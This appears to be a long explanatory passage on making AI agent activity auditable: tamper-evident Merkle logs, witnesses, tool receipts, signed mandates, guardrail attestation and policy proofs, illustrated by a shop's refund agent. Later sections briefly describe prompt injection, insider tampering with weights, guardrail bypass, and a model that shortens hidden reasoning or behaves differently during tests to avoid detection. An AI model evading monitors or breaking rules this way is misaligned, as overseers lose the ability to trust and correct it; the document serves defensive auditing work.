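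The auditor sees only the hash of entry 5, not its text. If entries are short enough to guess, the log should use hiding commitments instead of plain hashes.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof has three hashes for a log of eight entries and 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log of about a million (2²⁰).

Crosby and Wallach called their version a history tree. The largest public use of nearly the same structure is Certificate Transparency, a system for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. The companies that issue these certificates, called certificate authorities, could mistakenly or dishonestly give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162, replacing RFC 6962) specifies how the logs work. An authority submits a certificate and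 gets back a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time. Website owners can watch the log for certificates they didn't request.

The log doesn't check whether a certificate is legitimate, so people have to read it to find the ones that aren't. But browsers can refuse certificates that lack a signed timestamp from the log, which makes an unlogged certificate much less useful. Most agent logs have no similar enforcement. A payment company, for example, normally processes an agent's refund request whether or not anyone has logged it.

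### Finding every refund in the log

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a given entry, but an auditor may want to know whether there is a second refund call. Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding marks to the tree. The shop marks each refund call, and every node above a marked entry carries the mark too. Each node's hash covers the marks below it, so the shop can't remove a mark later without changing the root.

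When the auditor asks for all refunds, the shop sends the marked entries and replaces every unmarked branch with its hash. In the refund run, she receives entry 6 and the unmarked hashes L5, N78 and N14. Since none of the three has a mark, entry 6 is the only entry that the shop marked as a refund. Labels can also hold numbers. If every node carries the largest payment below it, for example, the auditor can request all payments above 50 dollars and check that the list is complete. She still has to check the labels on some entries, because a refund call that the shop never marked would not appear.

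The same method lets an operator delete old entries and prove that it kept all the required ones. In a test with four million entries, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the events from one computer, which removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree's nodes.

### Showing that a log has only grown

A log's root changes whenever somebody adds an entry, so an auditor who holds an old root needs to know whether the new log still contains the old log. A consistency proof lets the auditor check this without receiving the entries.

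Suppose the shop gave the auditor a root after event 6 and another after event 8. The smaller tree has only N14 and N56 below its root. For the proof, the shop sends N14, N56 and N78, and the auditor computes both roots:

- old root = H(1, N14, N56)
- new root = H(1, N14, H(1, N56, N78))

If both match the roots she received, the first six entries are the same in both logs. A shop that had changed the refund call in the meantime would need different values of N56 for the old and new roots. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For about a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

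These proofs help only if somebody requests them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the entries behind it. But auditors don't have to check every root, because checking roots at random will almost certainly catch an operator who tampers regularly.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest shop could keep two logs, each with its own root, and show the customer a log with one refund and the auditor a log with two. This is called a split view. All inclusion and consistency proofs would succeed, because each log is valid on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten split views in their test, and neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of them.

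The customer and the auditor would discover the fraud if they compared roots. They would also have evidence to show others, since only someone with the shop's key could have signed both conflicting roots. But people who use the same log often don't know each other. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem unsolved in their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

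Witnesses are independent parties that do the comparing for everyone. The specification *tlog witness* describes the procedure:

1. The log operator sends the witness its new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof against its own record of that last root.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root with the current time and returns the signature, called a cosignature.

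A witness doesn't have to read the entries and stores only the latest root and size of each log. Witnesses are therefore suited to large numbers of small logs, which would include the logs of most companies that run agents.

Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, explained in a mailing-list discussion that a single cosignature doesn't rule out a split view, because it shows only that the witness hasn't seen one. The operator could show each version of the log to a different witness. Readers therefore require a quorum, a minimum number of cosignatures, before they trust an inclusion proof, as *tlog cosignature* recommends.

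The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses would have to cheat for readers to accept two conflicting roots. If there are n witnesses and readers require q cosignatures, two conflicting roots need 2q cosignatures, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, at least one has to cheat if the quorum is three, and at least three if it is four. But a higher quorum also means that fewer witnesses can be offline before the log stops producing roots that readers accept.

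This protection depends on independent witnesses, and there are still few of them. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* describes ArmoredWitness as the first lasting network that can serve many kinds of logs, but a single Google team runs it. Google's other public witnesses are test versions, and transparency.dev says the production version is still in preparation.

Another solution is to publish the roots on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, comparing the logs with roots on a blockchain revealed all ten forks. The shop and the customer don't have to agree on witnesses beforehand, but the customer has to know which blockchain account belongs to the shop. The researchers project that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $6,885 for 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, and $2.30 on a network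 built on top of it.

### What logging costs

Recording an event in a tamper-evident log takes microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and used 512 bytes of storage per event instead of 272. *AuditWeave* (2026), which keeps a hash chain for AI-assisted work, takes 22.4 microseconds per event. That is 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory, but a model call takes thousands of times longer than recording the event.

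Signing takes more computation than hashing. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, signatures accounted for 83% of the processing time because the program signed a new root after every entry. Modern logs avoid most of this work by adding many entries before signing. transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports that Google's current log software handles more than 10,000 entries per second on a local file system. transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* reports that the load on existing certificate logs is roughly 300 certificates per second.

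Adding entries in batches causes a short delay. On a small, free Google cloud machine, Tessera handled more than 1,500 entries per second, but each entry took 1.2 seconds on average to enter the tree. If the refund agent waited for this after each of its eight events, the run would take almost ten seconds longer. An agent can avoid the delay by continuing to work while its entries are being added, but no published root will cover its latest actions yet.

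Large logs are practical too. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026) gives figures for a public certificate log that receives 14.5 million new entries a day. Its largest part holds 1.03 billion entries in 866 GiB, about 900 bytes each. An inclusion proof for one of them contains at most 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

| Source | Setting | Speed | Storage or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Simulated agent events on one computer | 48 microseconds per event | 512 bytes per event |
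| *AuditWeave* | Hash chain on one processor core | 22.4 microseconds per event | – |
| Crosby and Wallach | History tree on one core, 2009 | 1,750 events per second; 10,500 without signatures | About 170 bytes per event for the tree |
| transparency.dev | Tessera on Google Cloud | 5,000 entries per second | – |
| Tessera | Small cloud machine | Over 1,500 entries per second | 1.2 seconds until an entry is in the tree |

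At the rates Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, logging the refund run's eight events would take about 0.4 milliseconds and 4 kilobytes, plus space for any long prompts. Proving the run's two model calls with Sable, at 4,096 tokens each, would take 185 seconds and produce 270 MiB of proofs. That is nearly 500,000 times as long and about 70,000 times as much storage, so it is reasonable to log every run and prove only disputed model calls, provided the log preserves the exact inputs a later proof would need.

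### What a published root establishes

If an inclusion proof connects an entry to a root that the shop published on Monday, the entry existed on Monday and hasn't changed since. This guarantee assumes that the hash function is secure and that the auditor has the same root as everyone else.

Until the shop publishes a root, it can change entries freely. If it publishes once a day, it has up to a day to rewrite the record of what the agent did. In the estimate above, with one event per second and a root every 100 events, it has up to 100 seconds.

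A log doesn't show whether an entry was true when somebody wrote it, and it preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. The tree also fixes only the order of the entries, which may differ from the order of the events they record. Certificate logs, for example, don't have to list certificates in strict chronological order.

A tamper-evident log does not show that it contains every event, because an action that bypasses the recorder never reaches the log. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

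Finally, a root can't restore lost data. If the shop loses the text of entry 6, the auditor can tell that something was there but not what it was. So she needs either her own copy of the entries or an agreement about who keeps them and for how long.

### How long the evidence lasts

Customers and regulators may need a log years after the run, when some of its cryptography may no longer be secure. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used the hash function SHA-1 and 1024-bit DSA signatures, which were common choices in 2009. In 2017, researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and NIST no longer approves DSA for new signatures.

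Inclusion and consistency proofs depend only on the hash function. Signatures establish who published a root, and the time in a cosignature is only as trustworthy as the signature. Someone who could forge the signatures of a log and its witnesses could create a false log and sign its root with an old date. Inclusion proofs for the false entries would then verify against the false root. An auditor who had kept her own copy of the real root would not be fooled, because she doesn't need a signature to recognize it.

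Everyone else needs a new timestamp while the old signatures are still secure. An independent service adds the current date to the old root and its signatures, then signs all of it with a newer algorithm. Someone who later learns to forge the old signatures still can't produce a timestamp signed with the newer algorithm and dated before the break. If the hash function is weakening, the service has to sign new hashes of the entries themselves, made with a stronger function, because a timestamp on the old root would still depend on the old function.

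A certificate log can't change its algorithms while it is running. Laurie and colleagues require an operator who wants new algorithms to freeze the old log, publish a final signed root and start a new log. The operator can then destroy the old log's private key, so nobody can steal it and add entries.

A large quantum computer could break many of the signature schemes in use today. The specification *tlog checkpoint* therefore recommends signing roots with ML-DSA-44, a version of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common older scheme. The extra size matters little when a log signs one root for thousands of entries, but it considerably enlarges a certificate that carries several signatures. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) proposes building the log into the certificates to reduce this overhead.

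Fresh timestamps are more urgent because of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a program would not remove them. The companies did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days before the announcement, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call for a faster transition.

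Log operators can't tell from the announcement whether it concerns the signatures they use. The new standards replace older methods for signatures and key exchange, but not hash functions. This suggests that Merkle trees are unaffected, though the companies did not confirm it. An operator whose old roots have only older signatures can get post-quantum timestamps for those roots now, before anyone publishes a way to forge the signatures.

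## Linking model calls, tool results and actions into one record

A cryptographic proof covers one model call, and a log entry covers one event. Suppose the shop's model approves a 42-dollar refund for one customer on Monday and refuses the same amount to another on Tuesday, but an employee pays the second customer anyway. The shop could show an auditor Monday's proof with Tuesday's payment receipt. Both would be genuine and the log would be intact, so the auditor also needs evidence that connects a particular model call to a particular payment.

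### The fields that connect events

Published log formats connect events by adding a few fields to each entry.

| Field | In the refund run | What it helps an auditor detect |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response hashes | Entry 6 has the hash of the refund request, and entry 7 has the hash of the payment company's reply | An amount that differs between the log and the payment company's records |
| Session identifier | All eight entries have the same random number | An entry from another customer's run |
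| Previous-state value | Entry 6 has the hash of entry 5 | A removed, inserted or reordered entry |
| Nonce | The payment company's reply repeats a fresh random value from the request | An old reply presented as a new one |
| Agent identity | Each entry names the refund agent and its software version | An action by a different program or version |
| Signature | The recording program signs each entry | An entry written by someone without the key |
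| Time | Each entry has a timestamp | A sequence that conflicts with outside records |

Connecting a tool result to the next model call takes more work. The input of the second model call contains the instruction, the list of tools, the first output and the lookup result. A hash of this whole input can't be compared with a hash of the lookup result alone, so the auditor needs the text itself. She can then follow the money through the run:

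1. She hashes the lookup result and compares it with entry 4.
2. She finds the same result in the input of the second model call, and checks the hash of that input against entry 5.
3. She verifies the proof of the model call with exactly this input and output.
4. She compares the output, a request to refund 42 dollars, with the request in entry 6.
5. She checks that the payment company's signed reply refers to that request.

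Monday's proof would fail at step 3, because its input contains Monday's order number.

Formatting differences can also make the comparison fail. One program might write a request as {"order":17,"amount":42} and another as {"amount":42.0,"order":17}. The two mean the same thing but have different hashes. Log formats therefore need a canonical form, with fixed rules for the order of fields and how numbers are written.

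### Two proposed log formats

Two 2026 Internet-Drafts, which are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), define logs for agents. Both are individual proposals, not adopted standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record with 12 required fields, including the session, the agent's identity and version, the time and the hash of the previous record. Records of tool calls must include a hash of the parameters, and records of tool responses must include a hash of the response and the call's identifier. The current version dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

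The format is less strict about model calls, which have no record type of their own. The hashes of the model's input and output are optional, as are the nonce, the signature and the model's name. Even when the name is recorded, it doesn't identify the exact weights. A log can therefore satisfy the format but lack the information needed to connect it to a proof of a model call.

The August version added rules about when the agent has to write a record. In a high-risk system, the agent must write one record of the authorization decision before any payment and another of the outcome afterwards. A log written only afterwards can't show that anyone checked the 50-dollar rule before the money went out. But the recording program itself labels a record as "pre-execution", so an outsider needs an independent timestamp to confirm the order.

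Sharif estimates that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, and that an independent timestamp takes another 50 to 200. Signing records of the eight events in the refund run would therefore take about 16 milliseconds, and timestamping each one separately would add as much as 1.6 seconds. Each record takes up 500 to 2,000 bytes.

To protect privacy, the records contain hashes instead of the original text. These are plain hashes, so someone who knew the rest of a refund request could find the amount by trying every number up to 50. If a customer asks the shop to delete her data, the shop replaces the record with a marker that keeps the old hash. The auditor can then see that the shop deleted a record and what reason it gave, but can't check what the record contained.

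*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs the log of a whole session into one file, with a script for checking it offline. This version of the draft expired in September 2026. The hash of each entry covers seven fields: the entry number, session, action type, tool name, action cost, time and previous hash. It doesn't cover the inputs or outputs, so if someone changed a recorded refund request from 42 dollars to 420, all the hashes and the signature would still be valid. This contradicts the draft's stated goal of making any changed action detectable.

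Stone also acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain, that the timestamps come from the agent's own machine, and that the file doesn't prove who owns the public key. An auditor would have to get the key from a source she trusts, and would be wise to get the checking script there too.

### Signed statements and receipts

The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has advanced further. In June 2026, the IETF published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) as RFC 9943, a standards-track document. It describes a general four-step process for publishing signed statements.

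1. An issuer signs a statement that identifies the issuer and the subject.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its own published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

The document's examples come from software supply chains, where a statement might report the result of a security test. An agent's operator could sign a statement about each event, with the run as the subject. The statement can contain just a hash of the event, so the transparency service doesn't have to receive the customer's data.

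According to Birkholz and colleagues, registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it, not that it is true. The log may also list statements in a different order from the one in which the issuer signed them, so the entries of an agent run would still need their own sequence. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to accept only statements that have a receipt from a service they trust. If the payment company followed this advice for refund requests, the shop would have to log each request to get the refund paid.

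Several individual drafts adapt SCITT to agents in different ways. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the agent's operator issue the statements and an independent custodian run the log. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines chained receipts that include the verdict on each action. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026) covers permits issued before an action. An auditor who works with several companies may therefore have to read several formats. Emirdag's draft expired in October, and Toraman's expires in February 2027.

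### Research systems for recording agents

The log designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues has separate fields for what the model proposed and what the program executed. If the model requested a refund of 42 dollars and the program sent a request for 420, an honest recorder would put both amounts in the same entry. Other fields cover the rules the program checked, any human approval, the effects of the action, the sources the agent consulted, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task. The researchers left out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and because contracts may forbid recording it.

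These fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the rule check that applied to a harmful action. A text search of a plain text log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. However, the researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they compared their system with plain text logs rather than a commercial monitoring product.

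They also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent. The full system added about 14 microseconds per event, less than in the simulations, because real events filled in fewer fields. The system can encrypt each event with its own key, so the shop could let an auditor read only three events out of a thousand. This works only while the shop keeps the batch key secret, because anyone with that key can compute the key for every event in the batch.

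*Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a system that records agent actions in a Merkle tree log at the operating system level, so it can observe them without relying on the agent's own reports. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that this requires the agent's owner to control the machine, which the owner doesn't do when the agent runs on somebody else's servers.

### Receipts from the tools

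Tool results need separate evidence. In the refund run, a signature from the order database would add little evidence, because the shop runs the database and could sign any price. The payment company is independent of the shop, so its signature is better evidence.

Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives a call signs a receipt for it.

1. The agent gets an authorization token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
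2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service.
3. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the input and output.
4. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
5. The owner uses a hash of the token to find the receipts, then checks the signatures and decrypts them.

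Neither the agent nor the company that hosts it has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. In tests on a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. These times don't include sending the receipt to a real log, which the service can do after answering the agent. A receipt is 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the request.

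Sello protects an agent's owner, which in the refund run is the shop. The customer and the auditor couldn't decrypt the receipts without the shop's help. But the log shows, unencrypted, which service signed each receipt and which token it belongs to. An auditor who knew which tokens the agent had used could count the payment company's receipts and notice that there were two instead of one.

The owner has to trust each service to sign honestly and protect its key. A thief who steals the key can put a false date in a receipt, so Sello checks whether the key was still valid when the log added the receipt. A service could also sign two receipts for the same event, so Sello counts receipts as one event if they match in every respect, including the time to the second. Two separate refunds of $42 within the same second would also count as one, unless the payment company's replies differed, for instance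 by including different refund numbers.

The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera reports that none had adopted Sello in 2026. Most of the other receipt systems the paper compares place the signing key with the agent's operator or in the agent's own software. Such receipts can reveal that a model invented a tool result, but they don't protect against a dishonest operator.

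### Proving what a website sent

Agents also read ordinary websites that don't sign receipts. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, doesn't sign the page either. The website and its visitor share the secret keys that protect their messages, so the visitor could use those keys to forge a page that appears to come from the site.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, prevents this by dividing the visitor's keys between two parties.

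1. The agent's program and a notary each hold a share of the keys, so neither can create a valid message alone.
2. They use secure multi-party computation to encrypt the request together. The website sees a normal connection and needs no changes.
3. When the reply arrives, the program commits to it before it learns the complete keys.
4. The notary signs the commitment without seeing the page.
5. Later, the program can reveal selected parts of the page and prove that they match the commitment.

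With this method, the shop could show an auditor the refund listed on the payment company's website while hiding the rest of its account. The joint computation is slower than an ordinary connection, and the two parties have to exchange much more data than the page contains. The notary also has to be online during the visit, so the shop can't produce this evidence afterwards.

The auditor has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the shop, because together they would have the complete keys and could forge a page. She can avoid this by acting as the notary herself, but then she has to take part in every session she may want to check. In a variant that uses fewer resources, the verifier passes the encrypted traffic along and the program later proves what it contained. The verifier then has to be sure that her connection leads to the real website. With either method, the website may still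 have shown false information.

### Comparing records to find missing events

If the shop controls the recording program, it can leave out a second refund before anyone computes a hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches, and their log reveals a missing batch but not an event left out of a batch. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a rule that links every attempt to an outcome. The rule would reveal a recorded attempt that has no outcome, but not an attempt that nobody recorded.

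For agents with a verified identity, Sharif recommends a separate recorder, such as a network gateway that writes down each request before forwarding it. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit anything, but that depends on who runs it. A gateway run by the shop keeps a faulty agent from changing its own history, but it doesn't protect the customer from a dishonest shop. The gateway also misses any action that doesn't pass through it.

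Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, so that an auditor could use attestation to check that the shop hadn't modified the program. They leave this for future work and note that actions could still bypass the protected environment.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* by Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) describes a different approach, in which the user, the agent and each outside service keep their own records. Every request carries a shared identifier, so an auditor can later collect the records and match them. For most events in the refund run, the shop and at least one other party each have a record.

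| Events | Who outside the shop could have a record |
|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | The customer has her request, but nobody else has the 50-dollar rule |
| 2 and 5. Model calls | The model provider, and the router if there is one |
| 3 and 4. Order lookup and result | Nobody, because the shop runs the database |
| 6 and 7. Refund call and payment result | The payment company and the customer's bank |
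| 8. Final message | The customer |

If the shop deleted a second refund from its log, the payment company would still have a record of it. A false price in the order lookup would be harder to find, because the auditor might need the customer's original receipt, which isn't part of the agent run.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz say their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The shared identifier also makes it easier for companies to link a person's activities across services, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service or encrypting the identifier so that only an auditor can read it. This version of the draft expired in November 2026. In May, Kuehlewind (2026) had asked for comments on a plan for an IETF working group on the subject, in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*.

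Outside records can be incomplete too. Figuera warns that a log operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To address this, the operator can sign a statement that the answer is complete up to a certain log size, the auditor can download and search the entire log, or services can publish their receipts in several independent logs. Crosby and Wallach's labeled trees offer a guarantee similar to the signed statement. Downloading the entire log takes the most effort, but it doesn't rely on the operator to find the right entries.

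### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of some regulated products. An online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Under Article 19, the system's provider must keep the logs under its control. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

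The EU AI Act requires event logs, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence, and Stone notes that Article 19 doesn't specify a format. An ordinary database could therefore satisfy these articles, even if its owner could edit it without leaving a trace. A hash chain or outside witnesses would give a regulator better reason to believe the logs, but these articles don't require either.

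Sharif's checklist for complying with Article 12 includes details that the Act requires only for remote biometric identification, such as the reference database that a system searched and the people who verified a match. Remote biometric identification means recognizing people at a distance, for example by their faces.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment took effect on July 27. Some technical drafts still give the old date, including the version of Agent Audit Trail that Sharif published on August 19.

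## From a correct computation to the intended one

Suppose the customer in the refund run wants her money back for order 17, which cost 42 dollars. Her message also includes an old email about order 23, a 38-dollar pair of shoes that she has since decided to keep. The model takes the order number from the email. The agent looks up order 23, finds a price below 50 dollars and refunds the order.

The shop refunded the wrong order, even though all the evidence from this run checks out. The committed model produced both outputs from the inputs it received, so both proofs verify. The database returned the true price of order 23, the payment company signed a genuine receipt for 38 dollars, and the log contains all eight events in the right sequence.

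### Why the proofs cannot catch the mistake

A proof of a model call establishes that the output y equals F(W, x, r) for the committed weights W, the input x and the seed r. The pasted email is part of x, and the correct y for that input is a request to refund order 23, so the proven statement is true.

Soundness protects only against false statements, and a proof system that rejected this true one would lack completeness.

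A better proof system would not help either, because the formula has no variable for what anybody wanted. A second customer could send the same text and actually want a refund for the shoes. If r is also the same, then W, x, r and y are identical in the two runs, and any proof that is valid for one is valid for the other. A verifier who sees only the statement and the proof must give the same verdict on both, although only one of the refunds is right.

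The proofs still help an auditor find the cause by ruling out a cheaper model, an altered output and a hand-picked seed. She can go straight to the input, where she finds the email, but she has to judge for herself that the customer meant order 17.

### Other ways to get a correct but unwanted result

The weights may already contain a flaw when the provider commits to them. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists protection against insiders and against tampering during deployment among the benefits of verifiable inference. But if an insider altered the weights before the commitment, every later proof would confirm that the altered model ran. Evaluating the committed weights would help, but an evaluation covers only some inputs, and a model that handles 99% of test refunds correctly may still get the next one wrong. The workshop also discussed evidence about training, such as how much computation a developer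 used. That evidence would matter for agreements to limit AI development, but it would not reveal a flaw in the weights.

A hidden prompt can also be wrong from the start. With a system like Song's FlashProve-Next, the customer learns that the provider did not change the prompt after committing to it, but not whether she would have accepted the prompt, which could contain an instruction to discourage refunds. The provider could let an independent auditor read the committed text and sign a statement about it, but the customer would then depend on the auditor's judgment of what is acceptable.

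Untrusted text, like the pasted email, reaches the model from customers, websites and tools. Signatures can establish where each piece came from. Song's design also processes system text, ordinary text and tool results separately, so that a customer's message cannot contain the special markers that separate them. The model may still act on an instruction in the wrong part. Security researchers call it prompt injection when outside text changes what an agent does. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, which covers a payment protocol for agents, assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Song's system does not aim to ensure that tool results are true.

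Some instructions are too vague to check. If a shop tells its agent to refund "unsatisfactory" items, no evidence about the run can settle whether shoes that pinch are unsatisfactory. The shop can write a more exact rule or approve some examples in advance, but this won't cover the cases nobody thought of. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) notes a related difficulty, that a formal specification may leave out part of what a user meant. Comparing the specification with the user's written description won't reveal the omission, because the description probably leaves out the same part.

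Finally, training can give a model a tendency that conflicts with its task. For example, an agent trained on customer ratings might approve refunds that the shop's rules forbid, because customers who get refunds give higher ratings. A proof would show that the committed weights produced these approvals, but not why. Song gives a milder example, a model that strategically shortens its hidden reasoning, and states that FlashProve-Next does not protect against it. Testing the same weights and comparing many logged runs could reveal such a pattern, but a model that broke the rules rarely or behaved differently during tests could still go undetected.

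### Signed mandates

One way to narrow the gap is to record what the user authorized in a form a machine can check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases with signed mandates. Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most 100 dollars and won't be there when the agent buys them. The procedure in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would work as follows.

1. The agent drafts open mandates, which contain limits such as a budget and permitted payment methods, along with the agent's public key.
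2. A trusted interface, which may not use a language model, shows the limits to the user and obtains her approval and signature.
3. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant signs the finished order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates, which contain a hash of that order.
5. The merchant and the payment provider use ordinary deterministic code to check that the order and the payment stay within the limits.
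6. They return signed receipts.

If the user is present, she approves the finished order herself, so the open mandates are unnecessary. To stop an agent from buying several things with one authorization, the protocol forbids it from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. In a dispute, the parties recompute the hashes and check that the mandates and receipts belong together. The documents can then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

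A shop could use similar mandates for refunds. If the customer selected order 17 on a web page and signed a mandate for that order, the payment company would reject a refund for order 23. If the mandate covered any of her orders up to 50 dollars, the company would allow the misdirected refund. Narrower limits therefore give more protection but leave the agent less to decide.

Mistakes can also happen before the signature. AP2 does not specify how the agent should work out what the user wants before it drafts the mandate. The user has to notice any misunderstanding when she reads the draft. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that a purchase can pass every AP2 check and still not match the user's request. They also point out that the limits work only if somebody fills them in, and that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents does not.

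Their proposed defense, A-VIP, compares each line of the order with the product listing and flags spending that the user did not authorize. In their tests, the comparisons caused no false alarms. But if the agent picks a more expensive product from those on display, the order still matches the listing, so A-VIP has no mismatch to block. It then asks the user to confirm the purchase, unless she has already set a budget.

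### Proving that a safety check ran

Many agent developers use a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks some of them. Customers normally can't tell whether the guardrail is on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes how developers can use a trusted execution environment to show customers that it is.

1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which controls everything that goes into and out of the agent.
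2. The hardware measures the wrapper and the guardrail as they load.
3. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
4. For each reply, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the request and the reply.
5. The customer compares the measurement with one she computes from the public code, and checks the hash and the signature.

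The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The checks detected every change they made to the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it. Producing the report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

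A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still miss a problem. The researchers measured how well two of them worked.

| Guardrail | What it looks for | Share of problems it caught | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 54% | 59% |
| Loki | False statements | 81% | 71% |

A guardrail could therefore have a valid proof and still miss almost half of the unsafe content. Neither guardrail checks for refunds of the wrong order, so the misdirected refund could come with valid proofs from both. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail for gaps, and a flaw in the wrapper might let the private agent bypass it. To reduce the second risk, the researchers suggest that developers supply only prompts to the protected program, not executable code. They conclude that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

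### Proofs that an action follows a policy

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that agents attach to each important action a proof that the action satisfies a formal rule. Whether an action satisfies such a rule has a definite answer, while a guardrail that relies on a language model can misjudge a case. The recipient checks the proof before accepting the action and rejects the action if the check fails, whereas a log helps only afterwards.

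The method turns a rule into a formula that equals zero when the action complies and is positive when it does not. A rule that a must equal b becomes (a − b)². To require two conditions, the method adds their values. Neither value can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both are. To require at least one condition, the method multiplies the values. A range check, such as a spending limit, contributes 0 if the action passes and 1 if it fails.

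For the refund, a rule could require the agent to refund the order that the customer requested and to pay at most 50 dollars:

E = (refunded order − requested order)² + L

Here L is the result of the range check on the amount. A refund for order 17 gives (17 − 17)² + 0 = 0, so the shop can prove that the refund complies. The misdirected refund gives (23 − 17)² + 0 = 36, so no valid proof exists. If the shop had written only the spending limit into its policy, both refunds would give 0 and could have a valid certificate.

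The result also depends on where the number 17 comes from. If the customer selected her order from a list, the shop has a reliable record of it. If a model extracts the number from her message, it may take 23 from the pasted email, and the formula then gives (23 − 23)² + 0 = 0 for the wrong refund. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) builds on Aegis, an earlier proposal for proving that private data complies with a policy. Its proofs have the same kind of dependence, which the paper calls a committed-value assumption. The mathematics applies to the value the prover committed to, and someone else has to make sure it was the right one.

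*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) takes a similar approach and calls the result authorization evidence. Many systems check only that an agent has valid credentials. Authorization evidence would also show that a particular request complies with a policy in its context, without revealing private details. The paper uses an existing prototype to argue that this is feasible.

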